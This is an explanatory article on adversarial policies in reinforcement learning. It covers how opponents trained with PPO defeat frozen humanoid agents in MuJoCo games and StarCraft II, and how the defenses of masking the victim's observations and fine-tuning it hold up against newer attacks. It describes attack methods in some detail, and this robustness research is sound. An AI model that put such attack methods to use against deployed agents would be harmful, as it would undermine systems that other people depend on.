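# Fine-tuning victims and masking their observations as defenses against adversarial policies in reinforcement learning

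## The humanoid games and the attack of 2019

An adversarial policy is an opponent that an attacker trains to beat one particular AI agent. It makes only ordinary moves in a game the two share, and it often plays badly but wins because its behavior confuses the agent. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained such opponents against simulated humanoid robots that could run, wrestle and take penalty kicks. They and later researchers also tried two defenses, which were hiding the opponent's position from the agent and training the agent further against its adversary. Both defenses stopped that particular adversary, but neither made the agent hard to beat in general.

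The robots had learned by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. At each timestep the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and may receive a reward, and training gradually shifts it toward actions that bring more reward. The resulting rule for turning observations into actions is called a policy, and here it is a neural network. For contests, developers often use self-play, in which the agent practises against current or earlier copies of itself or of its training partner, so its opponents improve as it does.

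Earlier attacks on such agents had altered their input directly. *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) describes how Sandy Huang and colleagues made a Pong-playing agent lose in 2017 by adding a single rogue pixel to its video frames. Adam Gleave thought this was the wrong danger to study. He told the podcast host Daniel Filan that an attacker who can write into a robot's sensors has much easier ways of breaking the robot. Another driver or a pedestrian, by contrast, can change what a car's camera captures only by moving around in front of it.

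### The games and the victims

*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017), a paper from OpenAI, introduced a set of one-against-one games in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The players are simulated robots, either a two-legged humanoid with 17 powered joints or a four-legged "ant" with eight. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner and a blocker start face to face. The runner wins if it crosses the finish line; otherwise the blocker wins. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout between a kicker and a goalie, who must stay close to the goal. In Sumo, two humanoids (Sumo Humans) or two ants (Sumo Ants) try to knock each other down or out of a round ring.

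Each of these agents receives a list of numbers rather than camera images: the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, the positions of the opponent's joints, and a few facts about the game, such as where the ball is. The opponent's joint positions take up 24 numbers for a humanoid and 15 for an ant. An adversary that never touches its victim has to influence it mainly through those numbers.

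Bansal and colleagues trained the agents in pairs. For roughly the first tenth of training, each agent received small rewards at every step for actions such as standing up and moving forward, because a humanoid that cannot walk will never win by luck. Those rewards then faded out, leaving only the reward for the match result. When each agent always faced the newest version of its opponent, one side pulled ahead early and the other never recovered, so the team drew opponents at random from older versions instead. Even so, they noticed that agents trained for very long could overfit, playing well against familiar opponents but poorly against ones from a separate training run.

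OpenAI published the trained networks, and Gleave's team attacked them unchanged: one runner, three kickers, three humanoid wrestlers and four ants. Gleave told Filan that an advantage of using another group's agents was that nobody could blame the result on a mistake in his own team's training.

### The attack

The victim is the agent under attack, and the attacker controls only the victim's opponent. The attacker can play the victim as often as it likes and observe its actions, but cannot see the network's weights or internal values. The victim's policy is frozen, so it cannot learn from its defeats. Gleave and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that developers of safety-critical systems commonly test a model and then freeze it, and that someone attacking a self-driving car could buy one and keep resetting it to its factory state. The assumption is still generous to the attacker.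 Gleave compared the victim's position to playing chess with amnesia against someone who keeps coming back until they find a move that reliably produces a blunder.

Freezing the victim also simplifies the mathematics. The starting point is a two-player Markov game, a standard model of two agents acting step by step in a shared world:

$$M=(S,(A_\alpha,A_\nu),T,(R_\alpha,R_\nu)).$$

Here $S$ is the set of states, $A_\alpha$ and $A_\nu$ are the actions open to the adversary and the victim, $T$ gives the probability of each next state once both have acted, and $R_\alpha$ and $R_\nu$ are their rewards. If the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ never changes, its action is a random draw whose odds depend only on the state. To the adversary, the victim is then one more moving part of the world, like gravity or the bounce of the ball. The game shrinks to a single-agent problem, a Markov decision process:

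$$M_\alpha=(S,A_\alpha,T_\alpha,R'_\alpha),$$

$$T_\alpha(s,a_\alpha)=T(s,a_\alpha,a_\nu),\qquad R'_\alpha(s,a_\alpha)=R_\alpha(s,a_\alpha,a_\nu),\qquad a_\nu\sim\pi_\nu(\cdot\mid s).$$

(Some of the victims have networks with a memory. For them, the memory has to count as part of the state.) The attacker looks for the policy $\pi_\alpha$ with the largest expected total reward,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R_\alpha\big(s^{(t)},a_\alpha^{(t)},s^{(t+1)}\big),$$

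where the discount factor $\gamma$, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. Since the attacker cannot see inside the victim, it does not know $T_\alpha$, and so it cannot calculate the answer. It has to learn by playing.

Gleave's team trained the adversary with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an off-the-shelf method that OpenAI had also used to train the victims. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which alternates between collecting a batch of play and improving the policy on that batch, with a limit that removes the incentive to change the policy much in one update. The adversary started from a randomly initialized network and received a reward only at the end of an episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. It trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of the 680 to 1,360 million used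 for the victims. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores. Gleave had expected the method to fail, because a beginner should almost never beat a skilled victim and so should have nothing to learn from, but his co-author Michael Dennis kept trying until it worked.

### What the adversaries did

The team trained five adversaries per victim from different random starts, kept the best, and played 1,000 episodes with each pairing. Keeping the best of five would overstate average performance, but the aim here is to measure the worst case. The figures below are the opponent's win rates. Normal opponents are those from the original self-play training. The figures for normal opponents and adversaries cover one victim per game and come from slides by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, also titled *Adversarial Policies*.

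| Game | Normal opponent | Adversary | Random or motionless opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 47% | 86% | under 1% |
| Kick and Defend | 80% | 93% | 30 to 50% |
| Sumo Humans | 71% | 63% | under 1% |

The adversarial blocker in You Shall Not Pass drops to the ground, never stands up, and twists its limbs into odd positions. The runner has a clear path but fails to reach the line. The adversarial goalie behaves similarly. MIT Technology Review describes the striker doing a sideways dance, stamping its feet, waving an arm and falling over.

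The runner in You Shall Not Pass copes with unfamiliar behavior in general but fails against the particular movements found in 20 million timesteps of search. Opponents that move randomly or not at all are also strange, yet the last column of the table shows that they almost never win. This is evidence against the explanation that the victims had never seen an opponent on the floor and would have failed against anything so strange. The evidence is weaker in Kick and Defend, where a limp goalie already wins a third to a half of the time because the kicker often misses unaided.

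The rules also helped the adversaries. A blocker or goalie wins by default if its opponent malfunctions, so it doesn't need to do anything useful. Gleave's team tried an adversarial kicker only in early experiments, where it worked less well. Gleave suspected that an effective one exists but is harder to find, because it would have to topple the goalie and then score.

The original training rewards may also matter. Under the scheme Bansal and colleagues describe, a blocker that stopped the runner earned the full reward if it was standing at the end and nothing if it was not. Goalies earned one bonus for staying up and another for touching the ball. These rewards encouraged normal opponents to stay on their feet, so the victims probably had little practice against one that wins lying down. Gleave's adversary was rewarded only for winning, whether or not it stayed up.

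In Sumo Humans, the adversary cannot simply fall over, because a wrestler that falls loses at once. It learned instead to kneel in a stable position in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of episodes. Against the other two victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of episodes, less often than the best normal opponents did. Gleave and colleagues had also changed a rule in a way that favors this kind of attack. If a wrestler fell before its opponent had touched it, they scored the bout as a loss for that wrestler, whereas Bansal and colleagues had scored it as a tie.

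In Sumo Ants the adversary won at most 12% of games. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that victims are easier to attack when the opponent controls more of the numbers the victim observes; a humanoid opponent controls 24 and an ant 15. Gleave conceded to Filan that the comparison is weak evidence for this, because an ant has four legs and a low center of mass, which make it harder to knock off balance than a humanoid.

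The researchers recorded the activations of each victim's network, meaning the values its internal units take, against several opponents. They fitted a statistical model to the activations from games with one normal opponent and used it to measure how probable the activations from the other games were. Activations against the adversary were the least probable, and those against the random opponent were only slightly more probable. Those against other normal opponents looked almost ordinary, except in Sumo Humans. Since the random opponent hardly ever wins in You Shall Not Pass, unusual activations alone don't explain why victims lose to the adversary. Gleave guessed that a kicker learns to react to cues such as which way the goalie is leaning, and that the adversary exaggerates such a cue until the reaction throws the kicker off balance, but he said that nobody understood it well.

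### Why self-play was expected to hold up

The victims' weakness was surprising because they had spent their whole training against opponents that were trying to beat them. The games are also zero-sum in their win-or-lose form, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022) points out that this should make victims harder to exploit, since an agent trained in a game with room for cooperation may have learned to trust its partner.

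The theoretical hope behind self-play is that it approaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing its own policy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees its owner a certain average result, the value of the game $v^*$, whatever the opponent does. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, drew the consequence: an adversary could not exploit a victim that played such a policy. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measure how far a policy $\pi_\nu$ falls short of that guarantee by

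$$\delta(\pi_\nu)=v^*-\min_{\pi_\alpha}v(\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha),$$

where $v(\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha)$ is the policy's average result against an opponent $\pi_\alpha$. The minimum picks out the worst possible opponent, or best response. Many authors leave out $v^*$, which is usually unknown, and call the worst-case loss itself the policy's exploitability.

Computing an exact best response is infeasible in a large game, but researchers can train an adversary to approximate one. The victim's true worst case is at least as bad as its result against this adversary, so the result gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. If exploitability is the rate at which the worst opponent wins, the runner in You Shall Not Pass has an exploitability of at least 86%, and a better attack could raise that figure. A failed attack, like the one on the ants, doesn't establish that the victim is robust, because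 the attacker may only have searched badly. Researchers still use this method. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies it to an agent that plays Liar's Poker and treats the result as a lower bound, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains PPO "exploiters" against frozen players of the video game Street Fighter.

The attack also shows that self-play had not reached an equilibrium. The normal blocker won 47% against this runner and a different blocker won 86%, so the blocker's side could gain by changing its policy alone. This shows that the pair was not in equilibrium, but we would need to know the value of the game to say whether the runner's own policy was at fault, since some games favor one side. In sumo, both wrestlers have the same task, so an equilibrium wrestler would at least break even. The wrestler that lost 88% of its bouts to a kneeling opponent fell far short of that.

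Exploitability does not measure how hard a player's weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues illustrate this with chess, where a strong player who loses to one ingenious line of play is as exploitable as a player who always resigns. They suggest also looking at how much training it takes to find the exploit. The humanoids did badly by that measure, since a standard algorithm found their weaknesses overnight.

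Self-play can go wrong in this way when a game is not transitive. In a transitive game, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, so all policies can be ranked from worst to best. Rock-paper-scissors is the usual counterexample. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) explain in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play keeps producing agents that beat the latest version, on the assumption that they also beat all the earlier ones. If the game contains cycles, an agent can improve against one opponent while getting worse against another, and training may cycle without making the agent better overall. Practice against random old versions, as in OpenAI's setup, guards against forgetting opponents the agent has already met but doesn't prepare it for opponents it has never met.

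Among people, football and sumo seem roughly transitive, since professionals reliably beat amateurs. The ranking among these networks was not, and masking the victim's observations showed that it was cyclic. Gleave also told Filan that his team had tried starting the attack from a normal opponent instead of a randomly initialized network. Although that opponent already won many of its games, further training against the frozen victim did not improve it. The two had settled into a local equilibrium, where small changes no longer helped either side, and the adversaries that beat the victim came from a different part of the policy space.

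## Masking the opponent's position: the 2019 experiment and its re-tests

The fallen blocker in You Shall Not Pass never touches the runner, so it seemed to win purely through the 24 numbers in the runner's observation that give the blocker's joint positions. Gleave and colleagues tested this by hiding those numbers from the runner. This should have removed the blocker's advantage if it was winning through what the runner observed, but made no difference if it was winning physically, for example by lying where the runner needed to step.

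### The procedure and its results

The team left the victim's network unchanged but, at every step, replaced the opponent's position in its input with a fixed value typical of the start of a match. The victim still received the true readings for its own body. The team then tested this masked victim against the adversary that had beaten the unmasked one, without training either further, and also against normal opponents. The table gives the blocker's win rates in You Shall Not Pass.

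| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |

The masked runner beat the adversary about as reliably as the normal runner beats an opponent that lies still, but masking cut its win rate against the normal blocker from 53% to 22%. Gleave told Filan that masked victims do "terribly" against normal opponents because they don't see them coming. Not seeing the opponent matters much less against an adversary. A kicker that can't see the goalie can shoot in a random direction and still do fairly well, because the adversarial goalie isn't trying to stop the ball. Gleave and colleagues found a similar but less clear trend in the other games.

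The first version of Gleave and colleagues' paper, from May 2019, used masking only to diagnose how the attack worked. The published version added a section on defenses that covers only fine-tuning. They later presented the same masking experiment in their slides under the heading "Defence: Masked Victims". Gleave did not recommend masking for general use and proposed fine-tuning instead, because completely blinding a victim makes it worse against normal opponents.

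### A cycle with no strongest policy

As Gleave pointed out, no policy is strongest overall. The four win rates form a loop, shown as a diagram in the slides. The masked runner beats the adversary, the adversary beats the normal runner, the normal runner beats the normal blocker, and the normal blocker beats the masked runner.

One link in the loop is weak because the normal runner beats the normal blocker by only 53% to 47%, a margin that luck could produce between equal players over 1,000 games. The argument against transitivity holds without that link. If every policy had a single strength rating and a higher rating always meant better results, the runner that did better against one blocker would also do better against the other. But the masked runner does far better than the normal runner against the adversary and much worse against the normal blocker, so no single rating can describe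 each runner's strength.

### Why hiding information should not help

It is odd that a player should do better by knowing less. Gleave and colleagues contrast their result with a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. For an ideal Bayesian agent, which updates its beliefs correctly on what it observes and then picks the action with the highest expected payoff, free information never has a negative expected value. If $U(a)$ is the payoff from action $a$ and $x$ is an observation the agent could make before acting, then

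$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid x]\Big]\;\ge\;\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)].$$

The right-hand side is the best payoff the agent can expect if it acts without looking, and the left-hand side is what it can expect if it looks before choosing. An agent that has looked can still take the action it would have taken anyway, so looking can't lower its expected payoff by its own estimate. Looking can still lead to a worse result in a particular case.

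The runner lost 86% of its games when it could see the opponent's position and 1% when that position was masked. The same frozen adversary played both versions of the runner, so the difference can't come from the opponent adjusting to what the runner could see, which is how information can hurt a player in many games. An ideal agent that knew it might meet this adversary would have done at least as well with the position visible as with it masked.

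Unlike Good's agent, the runner can't decide to ignore what it observes. Training fixed how its network responds to the blocker's joint positions. Those responses were useful against the blockers it met in self-play, but against the adversary they make it fall over. Masking keeps the network from responding to those positions. Gleave and colleagues concluded that letting an agent observe more improves its play when there is no adversary but gives an adversary more ways to manipulate it.

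### How many numbers the adversary controls

That trade-off fits the sumo results. The attack did much worse with ants, which control 15 of the numbers in the victim's observation, than with humanoids, which control 24. Gleave and colleagues had predicted this difference because researchers had found that image classifiers are easier to fool when their inputs have more dimensions.

The comparison is weak, as Gleave admitted, because ants are also steadier than humanoids. Filan suggested pitting an adversarial ant against a humanoid victim, which would reduce the adversary's control to 15 numbers without making the victim steadier. Gleave liked the idea, but OpenAI had not trained agents for that pairing, so his team would have had to train their own victims.

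The masking experiment avoids this problem because it reduces the number of the victim's inputs that the adversary controls from 24 to zero without changing the victim's body. But it compares only these two extremes. Hiding the opponent's joints a few at a time would show whether vulnerability rises steadily with the number of visible joints or depends on a few of them.

### How exploitable is a masked runner?

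Gleave and colleagues trained new adversaries against their fine-tuned victims but report no new attack on a masked one. The 1% figure therefore describes a single adversary, which had learned to beat a runner that could see it. The normal blocker beats the masked runner 78% of the time, so the masked runner's exploitability is at least 78%, compared with at least 86% for the normal runner. The masked runner's true figure is probably higher, because the normal blocker had practised against runners that could see it. A blocker trained against a masked runner could learn exactly where it runs and stand there, and the runner would be unable to dodge.

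Could a runner do better by masking itself only some of the time? The following calculation is this author's own and does not appear in the paper. Suppose the runner masks itself at random in a fraction $p$ of games, and the blocker doesn't know which games those are. The win rates, in percent, are then

$$\text{adversary: } 86(1-p)+1p=86-85p,$$

$$\text{normal blocker: } 47(1-p)+78p=47+31p.$$

The two win rates are equal when $p=39/116$, or about 34%, and each blocker then wins about 57% of games. This is much better for the runner than a fixed choice, since against its worst known opponent it would lose 86% of games if it never masked and 78% if it always did. If the runner could choose only whether to mask, and the blocker could choose only between these two policies, masking with this probability would be the runner's equilibrium strategy.

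A real attacker could train a new adversary against the mixture instead of choosing between the two existing policies. Such an adversary might learn to tell early in a game whether the runner was reacting to it, then writhe on the ground if it was and block normally if it wasn't. If it could tell immediately, it would win 86% of the unmasked games and 78% of the masked ones, or about 83% overall. Training might also produce another behavior that beats both versions of the runner. The 57% is therefore another lower bound on exploitability.

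### Guo's re-test in five games

In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021) repeated the masking experiment but set the numbers describing the opponent to zero instead of to a typical starting position. They used the four MuJoCo games and StarCraft II, a strategy video game in which two players build armies and fight. They tested each victim against a stronger attack of their own and against their rerun of the 2019 attack. The table gives the percentage of games the victim won or tied.

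| Game | Guo's attack: unmasked | Guo's attack: masked | 2019 attack: unmasked | 2019 attack: masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 14 | 94 | 45 | 97 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 26 | 98 | 48 | 97 |
| Sumo Humans | 53 | 67 | 65 | 68 |
| Sumo Ants | 86 | 87 | 91 | 95 |
| StarCraft II | 2 | 24 | 64 | 98 |

In the first two games, masking worked about as well as it had in 2019, even with zeros in place of a realistic position. But the rerun of the 2019 attack was weaker than the original. The unmasked runner avoided defeat in 48% of games against it, compared with 14% in Gleave's experiment.

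Masking did little in sumo. In Sumo Humans this makes sense, since the adversary has to stay upright in a small ring with its victim, and it can physically block the victim whether or not the victim sees it. In Sumo Ants, a bout counts as a draw if one ant falls out of the ring before the two have touched. Guo and colleagues found that their adversary had learned to jump out on purpose, which masking can't prevent. The victim's 86% is high only because it counts ties. During training this adversary avoided defeat in about 88% of bouts, so the victim was winning about one in eight.

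The StarCraft II result is the strongest evidence against masking as a defense. The masked victim avoided defeat in 98% of games against the 2019 attack, so it could evidently still play without seeing its opponent. Against Guo's attack it avoided defeat in only 24%, so most of that adversary's success can't have come from confusing the victim with its appearance. Masking protects a victim from being misled by what it sees but offers little protection against an opponent that also plays well. Guo's adversaries, like Gleave's, had trained against victims that could see their opponents, so this experiment also didn't test an attack trained against a masked victim.

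### A reproduction that failed outside You Shall Not Pass

*Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a blog post describing a PyTorch reimplementation, reports that masking worked in one of four games. In You Shall Not Pass, masking raised the runner's win rate against the adversary from 30% to 99% but sharply lowered it against the normal blocker. In Kick and Defend and both forms of sumo, masking made the victims worse.

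The post's text and tables differ on how much worse masked victims did in the other three games. According to the text, they won less than 4% of the time against every opponent, but the tables contain many higher figures, up to 58.8%. The discrepancies for You Shall Not Pass are smaller. In the text, the masked runner wins 99.2% of the time against the adversary, and masking lowers its win rate against the normal blocker from 50.9% to 19.3%. The table has 99.4% and a drop from 48.9% to 25.1%. The tables still support the main claim. Against the adversary trained to beat them, nine of the ten victims in the other three games won clearly less often when masked, and the tenth did about the same.

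Against a goalie that doesn't move, the three unmasked kickers won 60%, 41% and 61% of games, while the masked kickers won 1% or less. A motionless goalie can't block a shot or confuse a kicker that can't see it, so the mask itself must have made the kickers unable to play properly.

The post attributes the problem to relative coordinates, because the victim in these games observes its opponent's position relative to its own. Suppose the goalie starts ten steps away and the mask freezes that distance. After the kicker has walked three steps forward, its network still receives a distance of ten steps, as if the goalie were backing away at the same speed. To represent a goalie that stays where it started, the program would have to reduce the distance to seven. According to the post, Gleave's code made this kind of correction, but the post's own test left it out as implausible when an agent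 is a black box. Gleave and colleagues describe the masked value only as "static", which could mean an opponent that stands still in the world or a number that never changes.

The reason for leaving out the correction is not convincing, because the correction requires only the goalie's starting position and the kicker's own movements, and whoever is defending the kicker has access to both. Relative coordinates also don't obviously explain the whole failure. Guo and colleagues fed the kicker constant numbers too, and their masked kicker avoided defeat in at least 94% of games. Either the two programs represented the goalie's position differently, or something else went wrong in the reproduction. The sumo results are harder to compare, because Guo's figures count ties in the victim's favor and the reproduction's tables appear to count only wins.

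### Blinding the adversary instead

*Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2023) reversed the experiment by hiding the victim from its opponent. In You Shall Not Pass, the normal blocker's win rate fell from 38% to 1%, because a blocker has to see the runner to get in its way. The win rate of an adversary trained by Gleave's method fell only from 56% to 48%. Its writhing evidently depends very little on what the runner does, which fits the view that it wins because the runner sees it.

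Sumo Humans again differed. The same kind of adversary won 22% of bouts when it could see its victim and none when it couldn't, although it avoided defeat more often when it couldn't see, in 83% of bouts compared with 61%. The Kick and Defend results are hard to trust because Bui and colleagues tested five kinds of goalie and their win and tie figures are identical before and after blinding, which would be very unlikely over 1,000 games each.

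## Fine-tuning the victim and attacking it again, 2019 to 2021

Masking hides every opponent from the runner, which protects it from misleading opponents but also keeps it from seeing the ones it needs to dodge. Fine-tuning, which Gleave preferred, changes how the runner's network responds to its opponent while still letting the runner observe it.

In the first version of their paper, Gleave and colleagues left fine-tuning the victim for future work. They expected that training against adversaries would prepare a victim for unfamiliar opponents, which self-play does not do. They also suggested monitoring the victim's activations for the improbable patterns that adversaries cause, and switching to a more cautious policy when these appear. The published version added a fine-tuning experiment, and the team thanked the reviewers for encouraging work on defenses.

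### Single and dual fine-tuning

To fine-tune the victim, the team froze the adversary from You Shall Not Pass and trained the runner against it, reversing the roles of the attack. The runner started from its existing weights, so it could already run. PPO adjusted its network over 20 million timesteps, with the same settings used to train the adversary.

In single fine-tuning, the runner played only against the adversary. In dual fine-tuning, a random draw at the start of each episode decided whether it faced the adversary or the normal blocker, so each took up about half of the games. If $w(\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha)$ is the share of games that blocker $\pi_\alpha$ wins against runner $\pi_\nu$, the two methods look for runners that achieve

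$$\text{single: }\min_{\pi_\nu} w(\pi_\nu,\pi_{\text{adv}}),$$

$$\text{dual: }\min_{\pi_\nu}\Big[\tfrac12\,w(\pi_\nu,\pi_{\text{adv}})+\tfrac12\,w(\pi_\nu,\pi_{\text{norm}})\Big].$$

Neither formula includes any other blocker. To be hard to beat in general, a runner would have to keep $\max_{\pi_\alpha} w(\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha)$ low, where the maximum is over every blocker that an attacker could train.

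Both methods worked against the adversary in the formula. Its win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. (The published paper has 87% where the first version and the slides have 86%.)

The runner from single fine-tuning, however, forgot how to play against the normal blocker, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A network uses the same weights in every situation, so training on one task can overwrite what it learned for another. During single fine-tuning the runner never met a normal blocker, so it lost no reward as its skill against one decayed. It could even have beaten the adversary by learning to ignore the blocker. That would have made it much like the masked runner, which won only 22% of its games against the normal blocker. The win rates alone can't confirm that this happened.

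Dual fine-tuning largely prevented the forgetting. The normal blocker won 57% of games against the dual runner, up from 48% against the original. With 1,000 games per pairing, the nine-point rise is about four times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But OpenAI had published only one runner for this game, and the rise might have been larger or smaller with another.

A robust runner would not necessarily lose the nine points, because if it could tell the two blockers apart, it could keep its old style of play for the normal one. If Gleave's guess about exaggerated cues is right, fine-tuning may have weakened the runner's response to cues that help it against a normal blocker. Fine-tuning still helped overall against these two opponents, cutting the runner's average rate of defeat from about 68% to about 34%.

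### The second attack

Gleave and colleagues then froze the fine-tuned runners and attacked them as before, by training new adversaries from scratch. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had. In their slides, Gleave and colleagues give the blocker's win rates against one fine-tuned runner but don't say whether that runner came from single or dual training.

| Blocker | Against the original runner | Against the fine-tuned runner |
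|---|---|---|
| First adversary | 86% | 11% |
| New adversary | 76% | 88% |

The new adversary plays differently. The first one made the runner fall without touching it, whereas the new one trips the runner up.

The new adversary also beats the original runner in 76% of games, although it never trained against that runner. Fine-tuning therefore probably didn't create the weakness to tripping. The original runner seems to have had at least two weaknesses, and the first attack exploited a different one. The new adversary wins at least three quarters of its games against either runner, while the first adversary is nearly useless against the fine-tuned one.

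### Did fine-tuning make the runner more robust?

Measured by its worst known opponent, the runner's exploitability was at least 86% before fine-tuning and at least 88% afterwards. Because these are lower bounds, they don't establish that the runner became worse, but they give no sign that it improved.

Gleave read the result more favorably in a 2020 blog post. He argued that the change from flailing to tripping suggests the new policies are "meaningfully more robust", though he allowed that they might have failures his team had not discovered. On this view, fine-tuning removed one kind of failure, in which the runner collapses because of what it observes, and forced the attacker to interfere physically. Physical interference is close to what a blocker is supposed to do, and an attacker that needs contact is more restricted than one that can succeed from a distance.

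The evidence for this view is weak. The second attack found an adversary that trips the runner, but reinforcement learning settles on whatever starts winning, even if a subtler method exists, so it might still be possible to confuse the fine-tuned runner. A researcher could test this by training an adversary that loses the game if it touches the runner, though failing to find one that wins would not prove that the runner can't be confused. Masking the blocker from the runner's observations would also help to check the explanation, since a runner that is being tripped should keep losing when it can't see the blocker.

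A defense can also be worthwhile if it makes attacks take a lot of training, even when they eventually succeed. Here, fine-tuning the runner took 20 million timesteps, and beating it again took the same number. But the defender also needs an adversary to practise against, and unless it can obtain the attacker's, it has to train one for another 20 million timesteps. The attacker also has the advantage of going last, because it can begin once the defender has frozen the new runner.

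### Wu's attack and the cost of forgetting

The 2019 adversary learned through ordinary PPO, with nothing to direct it toward the victim's weaknesses. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University developed two attacks meant to be stronger and repeated the fine-tuning experiment with each.

In the first, published in 2021, Wu, Guo and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded the adversary for pushing the victim's actions off course as well as for winning. They added this term to PPO's objective:

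$$L_{\text{ad}}=\lVert \hat a_\nu-a_\nu\rVert_1-\lVert \hat o_\nu-o_\nu\rVert_1.$$

Here $a_\nu$ and $o_\nu$ are the victim's next action and observation, and the hats mark what they would be if the adversary changed its current move. The term is large when a small change in what the victim observes causes a large change in what it does. The attack gives the term more weight when the victim's network appears to respond strongly to the adversary. Because the attacker can't look inside that network, it trains one network to imitate the victim and another to predict the victim's next observation. The attacker therefore has to know what the victim observes, which the 2019 attack did not require.

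In You Shall Not Pass, this adversary won about 60% of games, compared with about 50% for Wu's rerun of the 2019 attack. In simulated Pong, it won nearly every game, compared with about 90% for the rerun. The rerun's 50% in You Shall Not Pass is far below the 86% that Gleave's team reported. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to the choice of starting conditions. They averaged over eight training runs, whereas Gleave's team kept the best of five.

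They then retrained the victims only on games against the new adversary, as in single fine-tuning. The retrained victims beat that adversary in more than 95% of games. Against ordinary opponents, the runner won an average of 16.3% of games, ranging from 6% to 25%, and the Pong player won 41.4%. The original runner had won about 52% against the normal blocker in Gleave's tests, so the retrained runner had lost most of its ability. The loss in Pong is harder to judge. Both sides have the same task, but a rally that runs out of time counts as a tie, so two equal players could each win less than half.

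Wu and colleagues point out that forgetting helps the attacker. Suppose someone finds a way to beat the AI opponent in a company's online game. The company can retrain the AI on the recorded defeats, but it can't release the new version if that version loses to ordinary customers. The exploit keeps working until the company finds a way to preserve the AI's general skill. Wu and colleagues suspected that the lack of normal games in the retraining caused the forgetting, and they planned to vary the mixture of games.

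### Guo's attack and mixed retraining

Guo, Wu and others from the same group tried this with their second attack. The 2019 adversary maximized only its own reward. In a strictly zero-sum game this is the same as minimizing the victim's reward, but developers often score games in other ways. In sumo both wrestlers lose points for a draw, and StarCraft II players earn rewards for collecting resources, which doesn't directly hurt their opponent. Guo and colleagues therefore trained the adversary to maximize the difference between the two sides' expected rewards,

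$$V_\alpha-V_\nu,$$

where $V_\alpha$ is the adversary's expected total reward and $V_\nu$ the victim's. The attacker now has to know the victim's rewards, and training takes about 1.4 times as long. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that in a strictly zero-sum game their attack has no advantage over the original.

The advantage was largest in StarCraft II, where their adversary won 98% of games, compared with 31% for the 2019 attack. Both parts of the objective mattered. An adversary that tried only to minimize the victim's reward never won or tied, because the players start far apart and it has to build an army before it can interfere with its opponent.

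Guo and colleagues retrained the victims on games split evenly between the adversary and a normal opponent, and found almost none of the forgetting that Wu had reported. Over 100 games against a regular agent, the runner won 59%, compared with 60% before retraining, and the kicker stayed at 12%. The humanoid wrestler rose from 75% to 81% and the ant from 34% to 41%, though changes of that size could be chance in so few games. The StarCraft II victim rose from 46% to 83%, which is too large a change to be chance. Some of that gain may come from extra practice, since half of its retraining games were normal ones.

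These results don't contradict the nine points that Gleave's dual runner lost, because a loss of that size could easily go unnoticed with only 100 games before and 100 after.

Guo and colleagues also varied the share of adversarial games in the fine-tuning mixture from 0% to 100%. A larger share generally made the victim better against the adversary and worse against regular agents. For the runner and the kicker, even a 10% share improved results against the adversary. No single mixture was best in every game. In Sumo Ants the mixture made almost no difference to robustness, because a rule lets the adversary force draws and the victim can't learn to prevent them.

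### Retraining on one attack and facing another

Guo and colleagues next tested whether a victim retrained against one attack could withstand the other. The table gives the percentage of games the retrained victim won or tied.

| Game | Retrained on 2019 attack: against 2019 adversary | Retrained on 2019 attack: against Guo's adversary | Retrained on Guo's attack: against 2019 adversary | Retrained on Guo's attack: against Guo's adversary |
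|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 73 | 35 | 66 | 68 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 91 | 86 | 94 | 93 |
| Sumo Humans | 80 | 71 | 82 | 90 |
| Sumo Ants | 93 | 91 | 91 | 98 |
| StarCraft II | 87 | 4 | 99 | 89 |

Retraining a victim against the stronger attack also protected it from the weaker one, but the reverse was not reliably true. In StarCraft II, the victim retrained against the 2019 attack avoided defeat in only 4% of games against Guo's adversary, barely more than the 2% before any retraining. The victim retrained against Guo's adversary avoided defeat in 89% of games against it.

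In You Shall Not Pass, by contrast, retraining on the old attack worked nearly as well as retraining on the new one. This may be because the two attacks exploited the same weakness. Guo and colleagues found that in most of the robot games they produced similar activations in the victim's network, whereas in StarCraft II the activations were very different. Retraining seems to fix a particular weakness and to protect against other attacks to the extent that they exploit it.

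Guo and colleagues advised developers to retrain against the strongest adversary they can find. That advice depends on no stronger adversary appearing later. In 2023 Bui and colleagues built a stronger one by training a network to imitate the victim and giving the adversary the network's predictions of the victim's next action. They tested it against victims that had been retrained in several ways, and the table gives the victims' win rates.

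| Victim's retraining | You Shall Not Pass | Kick and Defend |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 10% |
| Against the 2019 attack | 46% | 31% |
| Against Guo's attack | 58% | 52% |
| Against Bui's own attack | 88% | 91% |

Retraining the victims on the older attacks helped, and Guo's attack helped more than Gleave's, consistent with the advice. But the retrained victims still lost about half of their games to an adversary they had not trained against.

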